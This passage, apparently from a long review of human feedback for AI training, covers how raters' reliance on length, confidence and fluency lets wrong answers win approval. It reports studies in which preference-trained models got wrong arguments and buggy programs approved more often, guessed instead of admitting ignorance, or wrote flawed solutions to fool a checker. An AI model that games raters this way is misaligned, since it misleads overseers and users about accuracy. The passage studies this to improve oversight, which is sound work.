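Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, put people back on both sides of the comparison. They took sets of texts that several people had already rated, treated one person's ratings as the score to optimise, and asked how much the other raters' average would rise. For gentle selection, with d again the square root of the KL divergence, their answer is

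gain ≈ Ad + Bd²

A = √2 × Cov(J, r) / SD(r)

Here r is the chosen rater's score, J is the average score from the others, and SD is the standard deviation. A is the covariance that determined whether mild training would raise accuracy, rescaled and with the other raters' average score in place of correctness. B corrects for selection starting to concentrate on high scores. When B is negative, the gain begins to level off, and the formula has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve.

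Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the items and tested the forecast on the rest. For a collection of rated news summaries, they gave more weight to those that one rater had scored highly, up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats. The other raters' average rose by about 0.21 points, and the forecast missed by 0.017 on average. A forecast based on how consistent the ratings were, but not on how closely the chosen rater's scores tracked the others', missed by 0.088. Consistency alone is therefore a poor guide to how much selecting for one rater's preferences will raise the other raters' scores.

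The method applies only under very light optimization pressure. Keeping the better of two answers produces a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the starting model, which is already outside the tested range. The KL divergence of Stiennon and colleagues' final models was more than a hundred times the range's upper limit.

The more basic limit is the formula's target, which Choi and colleagues call "a held-out human aggregate, not an unobserved latent truth". If all the raters overlook the same invented detail in a smooth summary, the formula correctly predicts that they will approve of it.

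### Whether raters notice a false sentence

Choi and colleagues took their news ratings from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which compared ordinary raters with experts on 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written research papers or a thesis on summarisation scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, with the article in front of them. One of these qualities was factual consistency with the article.

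The two groups' averaged scores were almost uncorrelated. Three summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace illustrate the problem.

| Summary | Consistency: experts | Consistency: crowd | Fluency: experts | Fluency: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Readable, with factual errors | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
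| Accurate, with clumsy repetition | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

According to the second summary, "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The crowd workers nevertheless rated it higher for factual consistency than the accurate but repetitive one. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers formed an overall impression of each summary, which influenced all four scores.

The crowd workers' agreement with each other did not reveal this problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.49, slightly above the experts' initial 0.41. After the experts rechecked the scores they disagreed on most, with their colleagues' scores in view, their agreement rose to 0.71. Some of that rise may be conformity, so the experts' scores aren't a perfect standard either. The near-zero correlation may also exaggerate the crowd's failure, because the experts gave most of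 the models an average above 4.6 out of 5 for consistency, which leaves few clear errors to disagree about. Fabbri and colleagues picked the three examples to make a point, so those may not be typical.

Stiennon and colleagues' raters seem to have done better on articles from the same collection, though the evidence is one small check. They tended to prefer an article's first three sentences to the highlights published with it. The researchers examined 20 cases where this preference was strong and found that in ten of them the highlights contained information missing from the article. The raters had marked those highlights down for it, as raters checking against the source should.

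Both groups could read the source, so access to it is not enough to make approval reliable. The most likely reason for the difference is that Stiennon and colleagues' raters had practised on cases with explained answers and kept getting feedback, whereas the crowd workers qualified through their record on other tasks. The comparison is rough, because the two groups answered different questions about different summaries. Neither team planted known errors and counted how many its raters approved, so neither study shows how often raters approve summaries with errors.

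Even the trained raters agreed less often once the models improved. When they compared two summaries by the larger model that had only imitated people, they agreed on the better one 71 per cent of the time. When both summaries came from the larger model trained on raters' preferences, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time, though the sample was small. Training had presumably removed many of the obvious faults and left differences that were matters of taste or took closer reading to see. Combining several raters' verdicts recovers some of the lost reliability. In the training data, the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for one rater. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one verdict per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

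## Length, confidence and fluency in ratings of chat answers

A rater can check a summary of a short post by reading the post, but chat answers rarely come with a text to check them against. When a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps, the rater may not know the answer either. Looking up every claim takes far longer than reading the reply, so raters fall back on cues, which are easily seen features that tend to go with correct answers. Length, confidence and fluency are such cues because they suggest that the writer knows the subject.

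### Why cues work for people and fail for trained models

Relying on cues such as detail and confidence is reasonable while they are hard to fake. A person who knows nothing about boilers will struggle to write four detailed paragraphs about one, and a plumber who is often confidently wrong loses customers. Suppose 60 per cent of the correct answers on a forum are detailed, but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Detail then triples the odds that an answer is correct, just as a rater's approval multiplies them by T/F. If half of all answers on the forum are correct, 75 per cent of the detailed answers are correct.

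A language model can write at length about any subject, so if raters approve detailed answers, training makes detail more common whether or not the model knows the subject. Once 95 per cent of both correct and wrong answers are detailed, detail is no longer evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct. A rater who still assumes that detail triples the odds of an answer being correct, as it once did, will put the chance that a detailed answer is correct at 75 per cent when it is really 50. Answers that agree with the user's view or contain many facts can mislead raters in the same way.

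### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the gain from preference training comes from longer answers. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences, sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide, and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band had to come from something other than length. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a set number of tokens. A panel of OpenAI models then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

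| Preferences | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with the learned reward | Wins with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, general questions | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Forum upvotes, technical questions | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Model-made preferences, conversation | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

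On the general questions, training hardly improved the scores of answers of a given length. The 2 per cent figure is rough because few answers before training were as long as those after it. A run with a stronger penalty for drift had more overlap in length and gave 15 per cent.

The last two columns match closely, but the judges were models that may favour length themselves. They weren't simply choosing the longer text, though. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, these were longer than the length-trained model's answers, yet on general questions they won only 48 per cent of comparisons. The researchers suspect that the drift penalty pushed the length-trained model towards more descriptive answers instead of padding.

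The human raters were only mildly biased towards length, choosing the longer answer 55.7 per cent of the time in the general-question data. But the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learns. It improved little on most comparisons, and in the few it learned easily, the longer answer had usually won. Nearly all its confident mistakes were cases where it scored the longer answer above the shorter one the rater had chosen. Much of the length bias therefore arose in training the reward model.

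These experiments can't establish whether length itself sways people, because longer answers may also be better ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* by varying the length of the explanation while keeping the answer the same. Their 179 participants each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each was correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one of 24 to 34 words, and some with no explanation, only a sentence stating the answer and the model's confidence in it.

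Participants trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants had rated the right one more likely to be correct 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so they were in much the same position as a rater who can't check the answer.

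### Taking length out again

Singhal and colleagues tried several remedies. The most obvious, subtracting points for length, stopped the model from learning at all on two of the three datasets. On the third, it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, and the panel preferred the ordinarily trained model's answers 56 per cent of the time.

Another remedy is to balance the data so that the longer answer is the preferred one in half the comparisons. On the technical questions, this shortened answers from 257 tokens to 148, and the panel preferred them to the ordinary trained model's answers 57 per cent of the time. On the general questions, the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5 per cent to 52.6, barely better than chance. Without length, it had learned almost nothing from those raters, so a length correction can only help a reward model that has learned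 some other sign of quality.

Evaluators face the same problem when they rank finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by the research group LMSYS, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high there. The Interconnects article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews contests between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from Anthropic, and notes that GPT-4o mini tended to use lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

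That August, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, recalculated the ranking to allow for length and for formatting such as lists and headings. In outline, a correction of this kind adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that voters prefer A = r_A − r_B + γ × (difference in style)

The fit estimates both γ and the models' scores from the votes. Say one model beats another 60 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are usually longer. If the fit attributes 0.50 of log-odds to the extra length, −0.09 remains, so the model would win only about 48 per cent of contests at equal length and would rank below the other. Li and colleagues found that their correction changed the ranking, and concluded that style had a strong effect on it.

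A correction like this removes too much if style and quality are correlated. If one model writes longer answers because it covers cases that the other leaves out, the correction attributes some of the benefit of that thoroughness to γ. The site's operators faced this problem in 2025, when they noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and a five-step scale of emotional tone to the correction. LMArena, now called Arena, cautions that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go with better answers. The corrected ranking is still useful for comparing models, but any model trained on the raw votes still learns the style voters prefer.

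### Confidence

Confidence is an even easier cue for a model to produce than length, since it only has to leave out "probably". In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five models to answer in different tones. Crowd workers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained a factual error and were told to check on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

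| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers | Lowest possible share of faulty answers that the crowd missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It assumes that the researchers were right, that both groups' samples were alike and that the crowd never flagged a sound answer, so the true shares are probably higher. For assertive answers, the crowd's false approval rate on factual accuracy was at least 91 per cent.

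The crowd also thought cautious answers had the most errors and assertive ones the fewest, while the researchers found the opposite. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The 300 answers were spread over five styles, so each of the researchers' figures rests on about 60 answers at most, and the differences they found between tones could be partly luck. But luck can't explain why they found errors in assertive answers eleven times as often as the crowd did.

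Separate raters scored the answers' overall quality, and these scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assured, so the correlation alone doesn't prove bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) held the answer constant when they tested reward models. They attached a random confidence score to each of two identical copies, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the original dataset had marked the answer as the worse of a pair. Preference data seldom contain explicit confidence scores, so the reward models had probably learned to favor assured wording and generalized that preference to the scores.

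Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training on a test of common sense. Before training, the models' stated confidence varied widely. Afterwards it bunched at the top of the scale. One of the team's remedies changes the reward during training to

r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. For an answer one point above average, stating 90 per cent confidence adds 0.8 points. For an answer one point below average, the same statement costs 0.8.

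The method partly worked on the common-sense test. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 17 percentage points to 5, and accuracy stayed at about 77 per cent. But the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one stayed at about 58 per cent, so the model had mostly become less confident in all its answers, whether right or wrong. The method also ties confidence to the reward model's ratings without using the correct answers, so a model trained this way would state a falsehood confidently if the reward model rated it highly.

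### Guessing or admitting ignorance

A taste for confidence has a further cost, because it punishes a model for admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose raters approve such an admission half the time. They approve a confident answer 90 per cent of the time when it is right, and a share F of the time when it is wrong. If the model has a chance q of being right, a confident guess wins approval with probability

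0.9q + F(1 − q)

With F at 60 per cent, this comes to 0.6 + 0.3q, which is more than 0.5 even when q is zero. Guessing then pays on every question, including those the model is certain to get wrong. With F at 10 per cent it comes to 0.1 + 0.8q, which is above 0.5 only when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In general, if h is how often raters approve the admission and T is higher than F, guessing pays when

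q > (h − F) / (T − F)

Training can turn a small advantage in approval into a tendency to guess. With F at 60 per cent, a guess that has a 10 per cent chance of being right is approved 63 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the admission. Under the exponential weighting described earlier, a β of 20 multiplies the weight of guessing relative to the admission by exp(20 × 0.13), or about 13.

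Better fact-checking by raters wouldn't be enough to fix this. Perfect raters approve every right answer and no wrong ones, so T is 100 per cent, F is zero and the threshold is h. If they treat "I don't know" as a failure, h is also zero, and the model gets the most approval by always guessing. In the earlier medical example, the model should name a disease only when it is more than 95 per cent likely to be right. To teach it that, perfect raters would have to approve "I don't know" 95 per cent of the time. Raters who approve 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones would have to approve it 86 per cent of the time.

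Real raters seem a long way from this. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of fault lowered an answer's overall score, and found that refusing the request lowered it the most and factual errors far less. However, a refusal isn't quite the same as an admission of ignorance. Raters were right to mark down Llama 2's response to a question about how to make sloe gin, which warned that doing so might be illegal and that some recipes were toxic, and suggested looking for alternatives.

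Steyvers and colleagues found that models have some sense of when they are likely to be wrong, but that their explanations convey little of it to readers. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence was higher for the right answer only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

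The team then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants had seen versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the team kept only the judgments where the version fitted that confidence. In these judgments, participants' trust followed accuracy more closely and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, presumably because knowing that a model is probably wrong doesn't reveal the right answer. Participants also trusted hedged answers less whether or not they were correct, which shows why raters may penalise hedging.

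### Fluency and apparent usefulness

Clear, well-organised prose can hide errors too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Readers can see a grammatical mistake in the sentence itself, but to notice a wrong date they have to know the right one or look it up.

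A 2023 study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues is often cited for the same point. Hosking and colleagues report that people in the study preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, and that Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style. These two figures don't show that people preferred incorrect answers. People usually preferred the human answer, and since 48 per cent of ChatGPT's answers had no errors, the ones they preferred could all have been correct.

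Hosking and colleagues also had models answer in simple language or in long words and technical terms. The researchers found errors in 25 per cent of the simple answers and 19 per cent of the technical ones, while the crowd reported errors in about 5 and 4 per cent. The difference the researchers found amounts to only about four answers, but if it is real, technical language was a slightly useful sign of accuracy that the crowd hardly used.

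People also misplace their trust in text that a model didn't write. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some without help and others with retrieved passages, a model's explanation or both. Those without help had little confidence in their judgments. Those with help had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong, and retrieved passages raised confidence more than explanations did. Reading something relevant seems to make people more confident, whoever wrote it.

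Most of these results come from models released between 2022 and 2024, and the effects may not be the same size in current ones. Later work suggests that the problem also affects models used as judges. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 paper, compared these judges' preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave and found no correlation. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites it alongside research in which matching a preferred style let models bypass safety guardrails.

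### Whether style is part of quality

Some of the apparent bias in these ratings may be good judgment. A longer answer may cover an exception that the reader needs to know about, and a clear proof is better than a muddled one with the same steps. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate when the extra length adds information. On this view, a developer who removes every effect of style also loses part of what users want.

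Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of people's preferences anyone can put into words. Instead of paying raters, they collected 317 million real judgments on 2.8 million texts, such as upvotes, prizes, accepted papers and merged code. The data cover 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. For each task they built three predictors:

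- The verifiable predictor uses only computer programs, which might run a piece of code or count its words.
- The articulable predictor adds criteria written in plain language, which a language model applies to each text.
- The full predictor is a language model trained on the texts and the judgments themselves, so it can also pick up preferences that nobody has stated.

The team scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they passed over, where 50 per cent is guessing. For upvotes on short stories, the articulable predictor reached 66.5 per cent and the full one 79.2. Those scores are 16.5 and 29.2 points above guessing, so about 57 per cent of the preference is articulable. By field, at least 85 per cent was articulable in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, compared with 61 to 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review, though some coding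 and mathematics tasks fell below 75 per cent. The verifiable share ranged from 13 to 80 per cent across tasks. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the inarticulable part is tacit knowledge, which people share but can't easily state, but they claim only to have ruled out several other explanations.

The best support for this reply comes from mathematics. On a question-and-answer site, predictions from programs that checked correctness matched the asker's choice of answer at most 55 per cent of the time. Predictions based on written criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" matched it 65 to 66 per cent of the time. So when people choose among answers, much of their preference can concern something other than correctness, and reasonably so. The askers may still have cared about truth. If nearly all the answers on offer are correct, correctness can't distinguish the accepted one,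 and a program may be a poor judge of a proof written in ordinary prose.

Deciding which features count as quality is also hard. Spangher and colleagues treated length as a distraction and removed its influence, which they acknowledge changes what the predictors measure. Someone who values thoroughness could object that this removed part of the preference they wanted to study.

The reply works well against evidence from overall preferences, such as Arena votes and the length of trained answers, but not against the experiments that asked people about truth. Steyvers and colleagues asked people for the probability that an answer was correct, and longer explanations raised their estimates without any gain in accuracy. Hosking and colleagues asked whether an answer contained a factual error, and people noticed fewer errors when the tone was assertive. Users may well prefer that tone, but it doesn't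 make an answer more accurate.

### Asking about facts separately

Developers could collect two ratings, one for how good an answer is and one for whether its facts are right, so that they can reward style without mistaking it for accuracy. But Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers rated facts separately and still missed at least 79 per cent of the faulty answers written in an ordinary tone.

Inattention doesn't explain the failure. As a test, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different question. Raters scored it below the other answer more than 97 per cent of the time. They also reported more factual errors in it, even though they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the question. Hosking and colleagues blame a quick first impression of the whole answer, as with the crowd's scores for news summaries.

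They suggest using trained and better-motivated raters, but they didn't test this. The suggestion fits the success of the closely supervised raters on Reddit summaries. Pay may explain the raters' mistakes as much as psychology does. Raters earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median earnings of more than £13 an hour imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read both answers, look up any doubtful facts and check each answer for at least seven kinds of error.

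## Reading questions and programs judged under a time limit

Hosking and colleagues' raters may have missed some errors because they were rushing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave their raters a fixed time limit and used questions with known answers, so they could measure how often raters approved wrong answers before and after the model's preference training.

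### The two tasks

The reading questions came from the collection described in *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Each concerns a story or article of about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. People who had read the whole text without a time limit chose the correct answer by vote. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. A language model chose an option and wrote an argument for it, and a rater then had three minutes to decide which option was right. The rater had the full text on screen, but finishing it in that time would mean reading well over 1,000 words a minute, so most could only skim it or search for keywords.

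The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct if it passed all the APPS tests for its problem, 34 on average.

The raters were reasonably well qualified. For the reading questions, the team hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 after a training phase. It dropped people with low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programs, the team kept 10 of 20 recruits, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing which model had written them, and no rater judged the same question twice.

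A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered the reading questions, and a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size wrote the programs. As with InstructGPT, training started with imitation and then moved to reinforcement learning.

### Three stand-ins for a rater

For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

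The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters tested programs. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple. To imitate this, the team gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. They defined the simplest tests as those that the most programs from the starting model passed.

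This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The two tests therefore predicted the raters' verdicts well, and they missed the same kinds of faults as the raters did. For example, a program meant to sort a list might work on three different numbers but fail when a number appears twice. Two simple tests could easily miss that fault, but a set of 34 would probably catch it.

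### More approval without more accuracy

Training raised approval in all three set-ups, while correctness hardly changed.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
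| Programs, two-test reward | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The false approval rates cover only questions that both the starting model and the trained model got wrong, so that both models' rates are based on the same questions. According to the team's sampling plan, each set-up had about 100 such questions.

The other two columns show where the extra approval came from. Let a be the share of all answers that are correct and approved, b the share that are wrong and approved, and p the share that are correct. Then

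approval = a + b

error = b + (p − a)

If p stays the same, the change in b is half the sum of the changes in approval and error, and the change in a is half their difference. With the general reward, approved wrong answers rose by 8.4 points and approved correct ones by 1.0. For programs, the entire increase in approval came from wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points, while approved correct ones fell by 4.8. A two-point rise in correctness would shift each of these figures by only one point.

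The raters were poor judges of the reading answers to begin with. They misjudged more than 40 per cent of them, when tossing a coin would misjudge 50. About half of the answers were correct, and in that case

T − F = 1 − 2 × error

With the task-specific reward, this gap between the true and false approval rates fell from about +14 points to about −17, so after training, raters approved wrong answers more often than correct ones. If the same gap held among answers to the same question, training the model further on these raters' verdicts would make it less accurate.

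The error rate rose for most raters, so a few gullible ones can't explain the result. It rose for 71 per cent of raters with the task-specific reward, 76 per cent with the general one and 90 per cent on programs, though the last result is barely significant (p = 0.049) because only ten raters judged programs. The raters also tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. On reading questions they used the full three minutes for both models. On programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

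Wen and colleagues read the raters' comments to see what had changed. The starting model's mistakes were often easy to spot, for instance because an argument contradicted itself or a program failed the first test. After training, wrong arguments were more coherent and seemed better supported, and wrong programs passed the raters' tests more often and were harder to read.

Stiennon and colleagues' raters could see that heavily trained models wrote worse summaries. But on the timed questions and programs, raters' approval rose with the reward, so a developer who asked them for a spot check would have concluded that training was working.

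### Rewarding correct answers instead

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness, rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false approval rate increased far less than it had with the original rewards.

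This comparison changed the reward but kept the training algorithm and the time limits, so it rules out the idea that any reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more persuasive to hurried raters. The problem was in the original rewards, but we can't tell from this comparison what it was. Those rewards could have reflected human weaknesses or lacked information that a person would use.

Rewarding correctness doesn't guarantee answers that people can check, either. The reading model wasn't rewarded for arguing well, and raters often found its arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found a similar problem with GPT-4-family models on grade-school maths. When they rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy was high, but people with limited time found the solutions hard to judge.

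To address this, they rewarded the larger model for solutions that were both correct and convincing to a smaller model. They trained the smaller model to spot errors, using flawed solutions that the larger model had written to fool it. As training went on, people judged the honest solutions more accurately, but the larger model solved fewer problems than when trained on correctness alone. People also became worse at catching the deliberately flawed solutions, so the method helps only when the solver isn't trying to deceive.

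### What the models had to go on

The most serious criticism of the experiment is that neither reward model for the reading questions received the story in training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this by examining the code, and reported it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Each model's input was only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could score how plausible the argument sounded but couldn't compare a quotation with the story.

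The language model had little more information, because the code cut its input to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average text. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened texts contained enough to settle the answer, and it rated them insufficient for 88.6 per cent of the training set and 86.4 per cent of the validation set.

Under these conditions, the covariance rule predicts no gain in accuracy but more of whatever style the reward model scored highly, which is roughly what happened. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. Always choosing A gets about half of the two-option questions right.

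For the general reward, they then gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer inputs, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52 to 50. When they removed the full texts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not decline. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the full text, while the new model or the new instructions must explain why the small decline disappeared.

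In a reply published with one version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they left text out deliberately to simulate people who can't check a long document in the time they have. They add that training software commonly cuts inputs, and that they never rewarded or demonstrated deception of human raters. A commenter on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Wen and colleagues' paper had presented its set-up as natural rather than deliberately flawed.

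The simulation defence is weak for the reading questions because the human raters could search the full text, while the reward model did not have the story. In Pang and colleagues' project, people with only 45 seconds per question got 48 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Without the story, a reward model is a much worse judge than the hurried people it is supposed to represent. It also had no way to penalise invented quotations, whereas the earlier project that supplied the task-specific verdicts had used a tool to mark which quotations were genuine.

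The human results still hold after the critique. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the ratings, and people with the text in front of them did approve more wrong answers after training. But the reading experiments no longer support the claim that ordinary preference training has this effect, since a competent developer would give both models the text.

The programming experiment is better evidence for that claim. Its reward closely matched what the raters did, and the information problems were milder. The experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

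Wen and colleagues chose the two tests that the starting model's programs passed most often. Those tests caught few of the model's mistakes, so training on them gave it little incentive to correct the rest. Their result therefore need not contradict Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites, where about three tests per task did nearly as well as a hundred.

### Pay and model size

The payment scheme probably did not cause the rise in false approval, because a correct rejection paid as much as a correct approval and the rates were the same before and after training. On reading questions, raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. On programs, raters who claimed to be certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who claimed 75 per cent confidence earned $4 or $2, and those who said they were unsure earned $2. A rater who thought a program was 60 per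 cent likely to be correct could therefore expect $5.80 for claiming certainty, $3.20 for claiming 75 per cent confidence and $2 for saying they were unsure. As Wen and colleagues warn, this makes the stated confidence hard to interpret.

The models' small size limits the conclusions more, since 7 or 8 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. Repeating the experiment with a strong model would probably require harder reading questions, because a strong model would give raters few wrong answers to approve. In Chandna and colleagues' check, GPT-4o with the full text answered 95 per cent of the training questions and 92 per cent of the validation questions correctly.

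Later work with other measures points in the same direction. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. The training also made four kinds of misleading language more common on a test of political neutrality, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Those last figures describe the model's wording, however, and a vague or evasive answer isn't necessarily both false and approved by a rater.

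### Time and skill

Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their experiment can't show how many false approvals the limit caused. Three minutes was certainly tight. They cite earlier debate research as a precedent, but *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) allowed five minutes per judgment. In its pilot, even strong judges who had already studied the arguments took a median of 117 seconds once they could see the text, and a quarter of their judgments took 195 seconds or more.

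A slightly longer limit might not have helped much. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot and found virtually no difference in accuracy. They acknowledge that people may have rushed under all three limits. Another possible reason is that a keyword search finds most of what it can within a minute, while reading the text takes a quarter of an hour, so an extra minute doesn't give people enough time to read instead of search.

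Pang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the effect of time limits, because they drew timed and untimed readers from the same pool of 45 people, who had all passed a reading test. Readers answered 48.2 per cent of questions correctly with a 45-second limit and 91.2 per cent without a limit. If they guessed at random among the four options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 31 per cent of the answers with the limit and 88 per cent without it.

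That comparison exaggerates the effect of time on ordinary questions. Pang and colleagues paid question writers a bonus when hurried readers failed and unhurried ones succeeded, and the unhurried readers' votes helped decide which answers counted as correct. Counting those votes seems to have made little difference, since the majority choice of three new readers, whose votes didn't count towards the answers, was correct 93.5 per cent of the time. Even allowing for the bonus, competent readers plainly lost much of their accuracy when they had no time to read. A developer who hires better-qualified raters but keeps the same deadline may therefore gain very little.

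Skill still matters, partly because it makes checking faster. The timed readers' accuracy rose from 39.5 per cent in the first round to 58.4 per cent in the last, probably because they had learned better ways to search. Other people can also do some of the work in advance. Parrish and colleagues' judges were more accurate when they had short excerpts chosen by someone who had read the whole text, but adding written arguments for each option did not clearly improve their accuracy further.

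Developers may be able to get careful reading without paying for more hours if they give each rater all the questions about one document, so that the rater has to read it only once. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers took about 50 to 60 minutes to read one text and answer 20 questions about it, or two and a half to three minutes per question. Wen and colleagues allowed at least that long for each verdict, but their raters judged questions drawn at random and so usually had a text they hadn't read. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers had no model arguing for the wrong option, however, so their accuracy might fall if they had to judge persuasive answers.

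## Specialists judging graduate science questions and research reports

Pang and colleagues' untimed readers needed only good English and time, because the text in front of them contained every answer. A rater who judges an answer about organic chemistry also has to know organic chemistry. Two studies give some idea of how much that knowledge helps. In one, specialists answered multiple-choice questions in their own fields. In the other, specialists checked claims in research reports that AI systems had written for them.

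### Questions that a web search doesn't settle

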